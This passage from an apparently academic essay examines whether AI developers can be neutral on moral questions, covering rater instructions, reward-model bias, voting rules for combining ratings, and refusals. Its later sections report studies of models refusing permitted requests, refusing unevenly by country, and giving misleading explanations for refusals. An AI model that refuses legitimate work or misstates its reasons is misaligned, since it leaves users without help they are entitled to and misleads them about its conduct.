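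Kirk and colleagues classify datasets by whether raters judge specific qualities, such as harmlessness, or simply choose the better response, and by whether the developer defines its terms or lets raters interpret them. Google gave the raters of its LaMDA chatbot detailed definitions of safety based on the company's own AI principles. Anthropic researchers studying harmful outputs deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset treats upvotes on Reddit as a sign of helpfulness, though nobody told Reddit users to vote for that reason.

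A developer that defines "harmful" for its raters puts its own view into the data, while one that leaves the word undefined lets the raters decide what it means. Kirk and colleagues warn that the second approach can look more democratic than it is, since the raters may be a few US-based workers. They don't recommend either approach for every purpose, but they want developers to say which one they used.

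An undefined word can also make raters seem to disagree morally when they don't. Suppose 100 raters all think that an assistant should explain the law on assisted dying, even though the subject may distress some readers. Sixty of them count a response as harmful only if it does lasting damage, and the other 40 count anything distressing as harmful. The raters will split 60 to 40 over whether the explanation is harmful, although all 100 want the assistant to give it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, because each rater would consistently apply their own definition. The developer would have to ask raters what they took the word to mean, or compare how different groups use it.

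Preference data depend on which responses raters are shown. If 80 of 100 raters pick a refusal over a one-sided verdict, the data will support refusing, even if all of them would have preferred a survey of the competing views. Adding the survey could also change how raters compare the refusal and the verdict. The choice model behind RLHF assumes that an extra option leaves the relative odds of choosing the others unchanged, but psychologists have found that irrelevant alternatives can influence people's choices.

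### The rater's situation

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that people's values take on concrete meaning only in a particular situation. Two people can both value compassion but disagree about what it requires, how to achieve it, or whether it matters more than honesty in a given case. The paper draws on feminist epistemology, which studies how a person's social position affects what they know.

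Arzberger and colleagues imagine a rater comparing two replies to a request for advice about stress. One offers practical strategies and the other sympathy. The rater happens to be very stressed herself and picks the sympathetic reply. The data don't record her mood, so training on her choice pushes the model to favor sympathy over practical advice in general.

One stressed rater would have little influence on a large dataset, but conditions shared by most raters can skew it. Most people paid to rate responses about assisted dying are not dying themselves, and they may have only a minute or two for each comparison. A short, tidy overview could appeal to them more than to someone who has just received a terminal diagnosis. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would measure the raters' preference more precisely, but the result would be no closer to what the patient prefers.

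Arzberger and colleagues recommend recording raters' reasons and circumstances, and collecting feedback from users after release. This would help in cases like the stressed rater's. But they admit that a situation involves an almost infinite number of factors, so the developer would have to decide which to record. Details about a user's illness or religion are also private, and some people will reasonably refuse to share them.

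### Political lean in reward models

Reward models can show a political lean even when they are trained on facts, which people can check without consulting anyone's values. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, then compared the scores those models gave to left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same political topics. The left-leaning statements tended to score higher. Existing open-source reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, showed a similar lean, which was larger in larger models.

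One possible explanation for the lean is that some political statements contain factual claims, and the evidence favours one side on certain topics, such as climate change. But many political statements are recommendations, and facts alone cannot establish how much a government should tax or spend. The truthfulness data could also contain unnoticed political patterns. Or the underlying language model could have already learned from its pre-training text which opinions tend to appear alongside accurate statements.

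These explanations have different implications for neutrality. A reward model should score a false claim about the climate poorly, even if one party makes that claim more often, but it has a political bias if it favours a tax policy because it resembles the writing of people who get their facts right. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to separate factual claims from recommendations. They also can't infer how far a finished assistant will lean from its reward model alone, because that also depends on the penalty for straying from the starting model.

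### When a model does the rating

Many researchers now use a language model instead of a person to compare the responses. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans", and found papers that justified it on the grounds that human raters are unreliable, slow or expensive. The method does make some of the earlier checks easier, because a developer can ask a model to judge the same pair twice, reword the prompt or swap the order of the responses, and repeat this thousands of times.

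A stable answer is weaker evidence of a view when it comes from a model, though. If a person gives the same answer a month later, that is some evidence that she holds a view, but a model might give the same answer every time because it is consistently biased towards longer responses. Similarly, ratings from 1,000 randomly chosen people give a good estimate of public opinion, while 1,000 ratings of the same pair of responses by one model only estimate how often that model will pick each one.

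Using a model to judge responses doesn't remove human judgment from the data. The model's standards come from its pre-training text, earlier ratings and any instructions from the developer. Smart and colleagues found that several papers reused Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, most of which came from about 20 workers. A researcher who trains a new judge model on that data still relies on those workers' judgments.

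Written principles make some of the developer's choices easier to inspect than unpublished instructions to raters do. But Kirk and colleagues point out that under some principles in Anthropic's original constitution, a model had to find anything "harmful, unethical, or socially biased" without a definition of those words. When 100 people interpret "harmful" differently, their disagreement shows up in the ratings, but a single model's labels may look consistent even though nobody has settled what the word means.

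A model can reasonably extend the judgment of a developer's staff if the staff check its decisions. If its ratings are supposed to represent public opinion, the developer needs to compare them with ratings from a fresh sample of people, and overall agreement isn't enough. If 85% of the public accepts surveys on assisted dying, a model that always accepts them will agree with the public 85% of the time but misjudge everyone in the other 15%.

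## Can conflicting ratings be combined neutrally?

Even if raters are well chosen and have settled preferences, a developer still has to combine their conflicting judgments into one training target. Suppose 100 raters rank three responses to "Is assisted dying wrong?" like this:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Decline | Survey | Verdict |
| 49 | Survey | Verdict | Decline |

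Declining beats both the survey and the verdict by 51 to 49, so it wins under majority rule. A reward model would probably score the survey highest, though. If raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by their overall win rate. The survey wins 49% of its comparisons with declining and all of its comparisons with the verdict, an average of 74.5%. Declining averages 51% and the verdict 24.5%.

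The fitted scores are about 0.71 for the survey, 0 for declining and −0.80 for the verdict. These scores imply that 67% of raters prefer the survey to declining, but only 49% do. The estimate is too high because each response has one score, and the survey's score must also help account for its always beating the verdict. If the model starts out equally likely to give any of the three responses, ideal training with β = 0.25 produces an assistant that surveys views about 94% of the time.

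If the developer leaves the verdict out, declining wins 51 to 49 under both rules, and the same training produces an assistant that declines 54% of the time. No rater has changed their mind, and nobody had ranked the verdict first. The outcome depended on the aggregation rule and the choice of candidates.

### The rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result that when raters disagree, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models have limited data, and the score of one response affects the scores of similar ones, so they follow Borda count only approximately.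 The theorem doesn't show that Borda count is a bad rule.

There is a decent case for it here, since all 100 raters put the survey first or second, while 49 put declining last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda count favours broad acceptability over a narrow majority, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options. This matters for claims of neutrality because a survey of views is an obvious compromise, so the aggregation rule could make an assistant look even-handed even though most of its raters wanted something else.

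The two rules often agree. With three candidates, a response wins under both if more than two-thirds of raters rank it first. With ten candidates, the share must exceed 90% to guarantee this.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues say this replaces Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win and would pick declining here. With small panels, the switch is only partial. If the developer drew three raters at random for each comparison from a large population with the same 51 to 49 split, the panels would favour declining over the survey only 51.5% of the time, and the survey would still rank first. It would take panels of roughly 460 raters for declining to rank first.

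### How the candidates affect the result

The result also depends on how often each response appears. If the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from the model's output, the survey wins whenever verdicts make up more than 2% of that output.

The numbers would be exactly the same if the third response were a slightly clumsier version of the survey instead of a verdict, and all 100 raters ranked it just below the original. Voting theorists call such near-copies *clones*. Language models routinely produce them, so the number of clones in the pool may depend more on how the model tends to write than on anyone's preferences.

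Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It provably limits the effect of clones, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness. For example, someone who fears that discussion of assisted dying endangers depressed readers may think that adding a helpline number to a survey makes it a different response.

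### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Perhaps a better rule would avoid these problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
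- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Borda count breaks the fourth condition, which is why removing the verdict could reverse the order of the other two responses. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies that condition but can produce a cycle. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. With their three options renamed, the votes are:

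| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Decline | Survey | Verdict |
| 4 | Decline | Verdict | Survey |
| 9 | Survey | Verdict | Decline |
| 4 | Verdict | Decline | Survey |
| 2 | Verdict | Survey | Decline |

Different majorities prefer declining to the survey (12 to 11), the survey to the verdict (13 to 10), and the verdict to declining (15 to 8). Borda count picks the verdict. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks declining. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks the survey.

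Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that ignore how strongly people feel. Even under those rules, some sets of ratings cause no trouble, since majority rule gives the 100 raters a consistent ranking. The theorem also doesn't show that all such rules are equally bad. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) concludes from it that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating raters equally. But Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all treat raters equally, and the difficulty is that they give different results.

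Mishra's practical proposal that developers disclose their voting rule in a model's documentation is sensible anyway. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) similarly recommends that whoever combines ratings should state which of the classical conditions their method gives up.

### Losing a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one response to another, Borda count at least ranks the preferred response higher, but a reward model may not. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that Bradley-Terry and a wide family of similar methods can produce this failure.

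A reward model can score an answer lower even when every rater prefers it, because all its scores depend on the same weights. Suppose two answers are identical except that one adds a helpline number, and every rater prefers that one. The model might still give it a lower score if the weights mostly reflect larger differences in other comparisons, and those comparisons have led the model to mark down long answers.

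Ge and colleagues also found that, in this setting, no rule based only on which option the majority prefers in each pair always respects unanimous preferences. They then designed a rule that ranks the Copeland rule's favourites as high as the features allow without overriding any unanimous preference.

Their impossibility proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often. The proofs also assume fixed features and simple weighted sums, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer models. Ge and colleagues say they did not set out to outperform existing training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that works on real preference data and violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

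### How strongly people care

Rankings leave out how much is at stake for each rater. Suppose we could measure how much each rater benefits from a response on a scale from 0 to 1. Both of these cases fit the original rankings of the 100 raters:

| | Declining: the 51 | Declining: the 49 | Survey: the 51 | Survey: the 49 | Average for declining | Average for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
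| Case 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Case 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The survey does more good in the first case, and declining does more good in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no amount of comparison data can reliably identify which response has the higher average benefit. They give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from richer families. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes the information, which greatly harms the few who need it. But they also warn that giving extra weight to strong feelings could give control to people with extreme views.

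Their proof assumes that people always pick the response they prefer, however slight the preference. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead assume that each person chooses with some randomness, and less consistently when the difference is small. The parameter *η* measures how sharply people distinguish between responses. At *η* = 5, someone picks a response that is better by 0.1 about 62% of the time and one that is better by 0.8 about 98% of the time. The randomness in people's choices would then reveal which response does more good, because raters would choose the survey over declining 67% of the time in the first case above and only 31% of the time in the second.

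It doesn't always reveal enough. Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

At *η* = 5 this distortion is about 2.5, so for some population even the best method achieves only about 39% of what was possible. When *η* is large, RLHF's guarantee is at least twice as bad as the best possible one. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *η*, or without limit if the developer chooses the pairs for comparison in certain ways.

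These are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data, so we can't infer from them how much benefit an ordinary assistant loses. They also measure success by average benefit, which isn't the right measure under every moral view.

### What each rule values

Developers don't have to use Borda count. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed training formulas that approximate other voting rules, including Copeland. The main options would treat the 100 raters differently:

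| Approach | What it values | Result for the 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each pair | The larger side prevails | Declines |
| Borda count | Broad acceptability | Surveys |
| Highest average benefit | The most good in total | Surveys in case 1, declines in case 2 |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Nobody does very badly | Surveys in case 1, declines in case 2 |
| Matching raters' first choices | Every view appears in proportion | Declines 51% of the time, surveys 49% |
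| Separate models | Each group gets its own choice | Declines for the 51, surveys for the 49 |

*Majority rule* is simple and gives every rater equal power in each contest, but it ignores how much the losing side loses. *Average benefit* takes this into account, but it requires a common scale for different people's feelings and gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 when two others give it 6. By reporting 0, this rater pulls the average from 5 down to 4. A developer could use the median instead, which would stay at 6, but strong feelings would then count for less.

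Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If 48 of the 51 raters who prefer declining falsely ranked the verdict above the survey, declining would win. Paid raters who see isolated pairs could hardly organise this, but a campaign group taking part in a public vote might.

*Protecting the worst-off* gives the same result as average benefit in both cases here, but the two can give different results. If one response gave 90 people 0.9 and 10 people 0.2, and another gave everyone 0.3, protecting the worst-off would mean picking the second, even though its average is far lower. The developer must also decide how small a group can be. If one person counts as a group, one objector could overrule everybody else.

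*Matching first choices* keeps minority views from disappearing. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that some randomness may be fair on controversial questions, because any single answer will leave out considerations on one side. But a user who asks once sees only one answer. And if 2% of raters preferred a response describing a lethal method, a model that matched them exactly would give it to one user in 50. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest merging several popular responses into a list of typical answers. On assisted dying, that would amount to a survey, which 51 of the 100 raters ranked below declining.

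Some methods randomise only when majorities conflict. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model so that raters would not prefer any other model's answers to its own more than half the time. Without a penalty for straying, the method guarantees the lowest distortion possible in the setting Gölz and colleagues study, and it keeps a similar guarantee when they limit straying. For the 100 raters, the trained model would always decline. For the 23 voters in the cycle, it would survey about 64% of the time, decline 27% and give a verdict 9%.

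*Separate models* for specific groups, which Mishra recommends, seem to avoid the conflict. He relies on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that letting people decide their own private matters can clash with preferences that everyone shares. Suppose Ann opposes assisted dying and Ben supports it, and an assistant could show the case for it to one of them or to neither. Ann would most like neither of them to read it, but would rather read it herself than have Ben read it. Ben would most like Ann to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides what they read, Ben reads it and Ann doesn't, even though both would have preferred Ann to read it instead of Ben.

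Mishra infers that no model can be aligned with everyone, but Sen's conflict arises only if the developer counts Ann's preferences about what Ben reads, and the developer can decide not to. Many people would call that respect for privacy, but someone who believes assisted dying is murder might reply that Ben's assistant could help cause a death. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that a national government may need one system for everybody.

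### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A developer can delay choosing a rule for combining ratings by storing every rater's judgment instead of only the combined result. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that keeping these judgments is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because disagreement reflects the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average of several raters' scores, but its creators later released the individual ones.

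Keeping individual ratings has practical benefits besides the lower toxicity that Ali and colleagues found when they did so. Researchers can test how the result would change under another rule for combining the ratings. If the data also show which answers came from the same rater, they contain information that pooled comparisons lose. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two linked comparisons per rater can be enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common each type is.

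Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each response a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested the models on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models detected the conflict without information on which raters had judged what. The team then penalised responses with widely spread scores. In one version, the model had ranked the harmful answer higher for 32% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The penalty reduced this to 13% without making the model less accurate at judging helpfulness.

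That penalty is useful against people seeking dangerous instructions, but on moral questions it favours the response that divides people least. Of the 100 raters, 51 rank declining first and 49 rank it last, which makes it the most divisive response. A strong enough penalty would therefore probably favour the survey.

The assistant must still give the user one answer. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissents. The comparison is good, but a dissent helps the losing side only if people can read it. If a developer keeps individual ratings in a private database, only its engineers can see the disagreement.

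### A fair rule, chosen in advance

A developer might reply that it doesn't need a perfect rule. It can choose a reasonable one before collecting any ratings, publish it and accept the result, much as a country adopts an electoral system before an election. This would stop the developer from trying several rules and keeping the result it likes best, and it would be good evidence that the developer aims to be neutral.

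Whether it achieves neutrality of procedure is harder to say. Voting theorists usually ask that a rule treat voters alike, so that two people could swap ballots without changing the result, and that it treat options alike, so that swapping the names of two options on every ballot swaps them in the result. They call the second property "neutrality", though it is much narrower than any of the four senses used for developers. Majority rule and Borda count both have these properties but still pick different responses for the 100 raters, so the developer needs another reason to choose between them.

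Choosing early also offers less protection if the developer can predict the result. Borda count is known to favour compromise, and opinion polls show where the public is split. A developer that wanted its assistant to survey views on moral questions rather than give verdicts could adopt Borda count on grounds of fairness and be fairly confident of getting that result. Or it could commit to the rule and later leave responses that give verdicts out of the candidate pool, so that declining to give one would win. So the commitment has to cover how the developer generates responses, how it pairs them and which ones it treats as duplicates.

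If the developer fixes all of this in advance, neither side of the assisted dying debate could complain that the rule favours the other, because Borda count treats verdicts for and against assisted dying in the same way. The procedure is neutral to that extent. But the raters also disagreed about whether an assistant should discuss the question at all, and on that dispute Borda count favours the response that is most broadly acceptable. The 51 who wanted the assistant to decline could fairly object to its result because they were the majority. Under majority rule, the other 49 could also fairly object that they got their last choice when a response that everyone ranked first or second was available.

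The developer can still defend either rule without taking a view on assisted dying. A Catholic and a utilitarian could both accept reasons such as "we avoid responses that many people find unacceptable" and "the larger side should prevail". Neutrality of justification may therefore still be possible, provided the developer would give the same reason if the result had favored the other side.

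## Is declining to answer a moral question neutral?

A developer whose raters disagree about assisted dying could train its assistant not to give a verdict, so that it can't take the wrong position. The assistant could withhold a verdict in several ways, and each assumes something about the question or about the assistant, even though taking no position seems neutral.

### Ways to withhold a verdict

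The assistant can *refuse*, saying that it doesn't discuss assisted dying. Refusing assumes that the assistant lacks the standing to answer, or that answering is too risky, but it doesn't imply that the question is open. A doctor who won't discuss religion with her patients may be sure that God exists.

An assistant can *change the subject*, for example by listing the countries where assisted dying is legal. This assumes that other information will serve the user well enough. Fisher and colleagues call this avoidance and warn that it can introduce a subtle bias. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%. Similarly, someone who asks whether assisted dying is wrong and learns only that it is illegal may conclude that it is wrong.

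If the assistant *surveys the main views*, it treats the question as open and the views on its list as reasonable. Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague, so it does little to help the developer choose which views to include. A survey can also mislead users by giving a weak view as much space as a strong one.

Finally, the assistant can say that it is *unsure*. This implies that the arguments don't clearly favour either side, which people who find them decisive will dispute. It also describes the assistant itself, and would be misleading if the assistant consistently argued for one side whenever users asked less directly.

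All of these responses allow for a correct answer. "There is no right or wrong answer here" denies that one exists, which is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with whether moral claims can be true. A Catholic who opposes assisted dying and a utilitarian who supports it could both reject that statement. "This is a deeply personal decision" is also more contentious than it sounds, because the two sides disagree about whether the decision belongs to the patient alone.

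The reasons an assistant gives for refusing matter too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusals that give no reason from those that cite inability, company policy or ethics. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and most models mainly gave ethical reasons. They didn't test moral questions, so assistants may behave differently when asked about assisted dying, but the distinction still applies. If a user wants help with an essay in favour of assisted dying, "my developer's policy is not to write about this" attributes the refusal to the company. "It would be wrong to argue for this" calls the request wrong, a judgment that people who support assisted dying would reject.

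### Assisted dying and slavery

Most people would accept a balanced survey of views on assisted dying but not on slavery. They would find it hardly more acceptable for an assistant to claim to be unsure whether slavery was wrong, or to refuse to say. So a developer has to either have the assistant withhold verdicts on all moral questions, including slavery, or decide which questions are contested and which are settled.

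A policy of declining every moral question avoids having to sort contested questions from settled ones, but it treats the case for slavery as something an assistant should not judge. That is also a moral choice, and a bad one. A policy of declining only contested questions requires a criterion for what counts as contested.

A developer could use opinion polls, which anyone can check, to decide which moral questions are contested. But a poll-based rule would have classed slavery as contested in 1850, when Americans disagreed about it so deeply that they were at war over it eleven years later, especially since pollsters would probably not have asked enslaved people. The developer would also have to choose a cutoff. If 15% of people disagree with the majority, the question is contested under a 10% cutoff but settled under a 20% cutoff.

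An assistant's answer also depends on which population's views it follows. Most people in Sweden accept homosexuality and most people in Nigeria do not. An assistant that followed national polls would give opposite verdicts in the two countries. One that followed a worldwide poll might treat the question as open everywhere, although large majorities in both countries think it is settled.

The law has similar problems, since slavery was legal in much of the world for most of history. Expert opinion works better for factual questions, but on assisted dying the developer would have to choose between philosophers, theologians and doctors.

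A more promising criterion is whether *reasonable* people disagree. This gives the right answer about slavery in any century, because slaveholders could not justify slavery to the people they enslaved on terms those people had reason to accept. But it relies on the moral idea that people owe one another a justification, so the developer can't find out who is reasonable just by counting opinions.

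Deciding which moral questions are settled is therefore a moral judgment, although that doesn't make it arbitrary. Almost nobody today objects to treating the wrongness of slavery as settled. The difficult questions are those where people disagree about whether the disagreement is reasonable. Someone who thinks assisted dying is murder may want the question treated as settled, like slavery. Someone who thinks it is cruel to make a dying person suffer against their will may also want it treated as settled, but in favor of allowing assisted dying.

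### Topics that models avoid

Companies may sort topics without publishing a list, and their models may avoid some topics without anyone having decided they should. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, looked for such patterns using 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues. Most of the issues came from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics, and 20 were subjects that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the pages. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

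This is a useful test because the pages are encyclopaedic and nobody is asking the model for an opinion. Refusals were rare, with average rates from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the system, but they changed over time in ways no company had announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing people to sue anyone who sends the drugs by post.

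The timing doesn't show what caused these changes, and Dai and colleagues present them as leads for others to investigate. Their measure also picks up refusals that may have little to do with the topic. In the first round of tests, GPT-4.1 attributed 103 of its 166 refusals to the length of the text, so the team later retried such requests with shorter excerpts. Still, if the topics a model avoids can change within weeks without notice, users can't tell whether the developer is applying a consistent criterion.

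### Does silence favour the stronger side?

Fisher and colleagues claim that inaction favours the stronger side. They cite Iwasa, who discusses an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally.

The younger child may find this an odd kind of neutrality, but Raz concludes, and Iwasa accepts, that the father can be neutral and still be unfair. The example shows that neutrality is sometimes the wrong policy, not that silence takes a side. It also counts as much against answers that survey both sides as against refusals, because giving both sides equal space is like helping both children equally.

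Another of Raz's examples is a bigger problem for neutrality. Uruguay had no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have supplied something useful to both countries, but only one of them was short of it. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay was hindering that country by doing nothing. If not, Uruguay would have given up its neutrality by starting to send supplies. Whether Uruguay was neutral in doing nothing depends on the baseline used to judge it, and Raz thinks there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

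The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' reasonable expectations provide a baseline. Countries go to war with some idea of who will supply them, and a third party stays neutral by doing what they had reason to expect. Iwasa rightly objects that people with different assumptions will have different expectations, but expectations can still settle some cases. If an assistant writes persuasive essays about nuclear power and school uniforms, its users have good reason to expect one about assisted dying, whereas users of an assistant that only helps with tax forms do not. When the general assistant refuses, a small campaign group with no professional writers probably loses more than a national church or medical association does, so the refusal can favour the stronger side.

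The effect of a refusal on the user's opinion also depends on the baseline. A refusal leaves opinion unchanged compared with a world without assistants. But if the user would otherwise have gone to a library, where they might have read both cases, a refusal means they encounter fewer arguments and are probably more likely to keep the view they already had.

Refusals may favour the status quo, but the status quo differs between countries. Refusing to discuss assisted dying may help to preserve the ban where it is illegal and help to keep it legal in Canada. A worldwide policy of refusing could therefore help different sides in different countries. Such a policy would fail neutrality of effect in each country, but it would be weak evidence of a partisan aim.

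A developer's silence matters more than an individual's because the same policy applies to millions of conversations. A teacher who keeps her opinion of assisted dying to herself might affect 30 pupils, who will hear from other teachers too. Suppose 10 million people who oppose assisted dying ask an assistant about it, and 1% would change their minds after reading a survey. The developer's choice between refusals and surveys then affects the opinions of 100,000 people. That number is the same whichever policy the developer chooses, so it can't be used to decide which one is neutral.

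### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Refusals protect the status quo most directly when a user wants help getting around a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on such requests. The rules were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without proper authority, or the user had a good reason to be an exception. Some cases used fair rules for comparison. Google's Gemini wrote the 1,290 cases, and automated checks rejected any where an intended injustice wasn't obvious.

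The models declined to help in 75.4% of 19,430 responses about bad rules. This figure includes long, sympathetic replies that didn't give users the help they had asked for. Some requests involved knowledge that other people could use to cause harm, but the models also declined 59.6% of the requests that the checks classified as safe. They did distinguish between bad and fair rules, helping about six times as often with bad ones (24.6%) as with fair ones (4.2%).

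In 57.5% of the responses about bad rules, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. The true figure is probably lower, because the model that classified the responses found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Even so, models frequently questioned a rule and then declined to help the user break it. These refusals left the user in the same position as if the model had concluded that the rule was binding.

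Pattison and colleagues call this a failure of moral reasoning, which seems too harsh for some of the cases. Their cases contain the facts needed to judge the rule, whereas a real assistant hears one side of a story and can't check it. A tenant who says a housing rule is discriminatory may be right, or may have left something out. A developer could therefore tell its assistant to be cautious without favouring landlords over tenants. The tenants would still be harmed most, much like the younger child in Montefiore's example.

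Pattison and colleagues also worry about the long-term effect of refusals. People have usually learned how to deal with unfair rules from public forums, where the answers remain available to others. If they ask a model in private instead and it refuses, they get no answer and the forums stop growing. This makes the library a more relevant baseline than a world where nobody had any help.

Refusing less often doesn't by itself solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, the highest rate in the study, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair ones. Because the cases involved only obvious injustice, the results don't show how models treat rules that people reasonably disagree about, such as a ban on assisted dying.

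### Refusing one side more than the other

A refusal policy is much harder to defend as neutral if it affects one side of a debate more than the other. If an assistant writes essays against assisted dying but refuses to write essays in favour of it, the policy is one-sided, even though each refusal may look like caution.

The best evidence of uneven refusals comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies on requests about ten places. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them.

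| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion on a leader or institution | 41% | 41% |
| Material that justifies or satirises violence | 94% | 92% |

The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. So some of these models would be less likely to help people in Brisbane protest against the Saudi government than against the British one.

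Models' explanations for refusing could also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The explanation in one refusal concerning Turkey's president was that the rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". Such a rule could reasonably be called procedurally neutral, but the model wasn't following it. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

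The study can't identify the cause either. The pattern may come from pre-training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate although its laws protect free speech, so local law can't be the whole explanation. The models also differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the requests for flyers and poems about restrictive places and none of those about permissive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none at all. The study covered only ten places, so the size of the overall gap is uncertain, and the companies have since released newer models.

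For the opinion requests, by contrast, models were on average equally likely to withhold an opinion about either group of governments, although the margin of error allows for a moderate difference in either direction. The 41% includes both outright refusals and balanced answers that didn't end in a yes or a no, because the Board counted both as refusals.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. They mentioned risk in their reasoning in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% when they advised against protests in permissive places. A warning that protesters may be arrested doesn't endorse the government that arrests them, but it could discourage protest. The models that rarely refused had the most influence on these results, because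 they gave the most opinions.

An assistant can therefore be fairly even-handed in withholding its own opinions but quite uneven in helping users express theirs. A developer that checks only how the assistant handles its own opinions could miss this unevenness.

### When refusals count as consistency

Researchers can also look for uneven refusals by asking a model to argue both sides of the same issue. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) used a language model to turn controversies described on Wikipedia into about 115,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asks the model being tested to explain why it holds a certain view, and the other asks why it holds the opposite view. A judge model then scores how far the two answers agree.

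On their scale from 0 to 100, a model gets 100 for a pair if both answers fully support the same view, and 0 if they completely contradict each other. It also gets 100 for refusing both prompts and 50 for refusing only one. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Consistency score | Refused one side only | Refused both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
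| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

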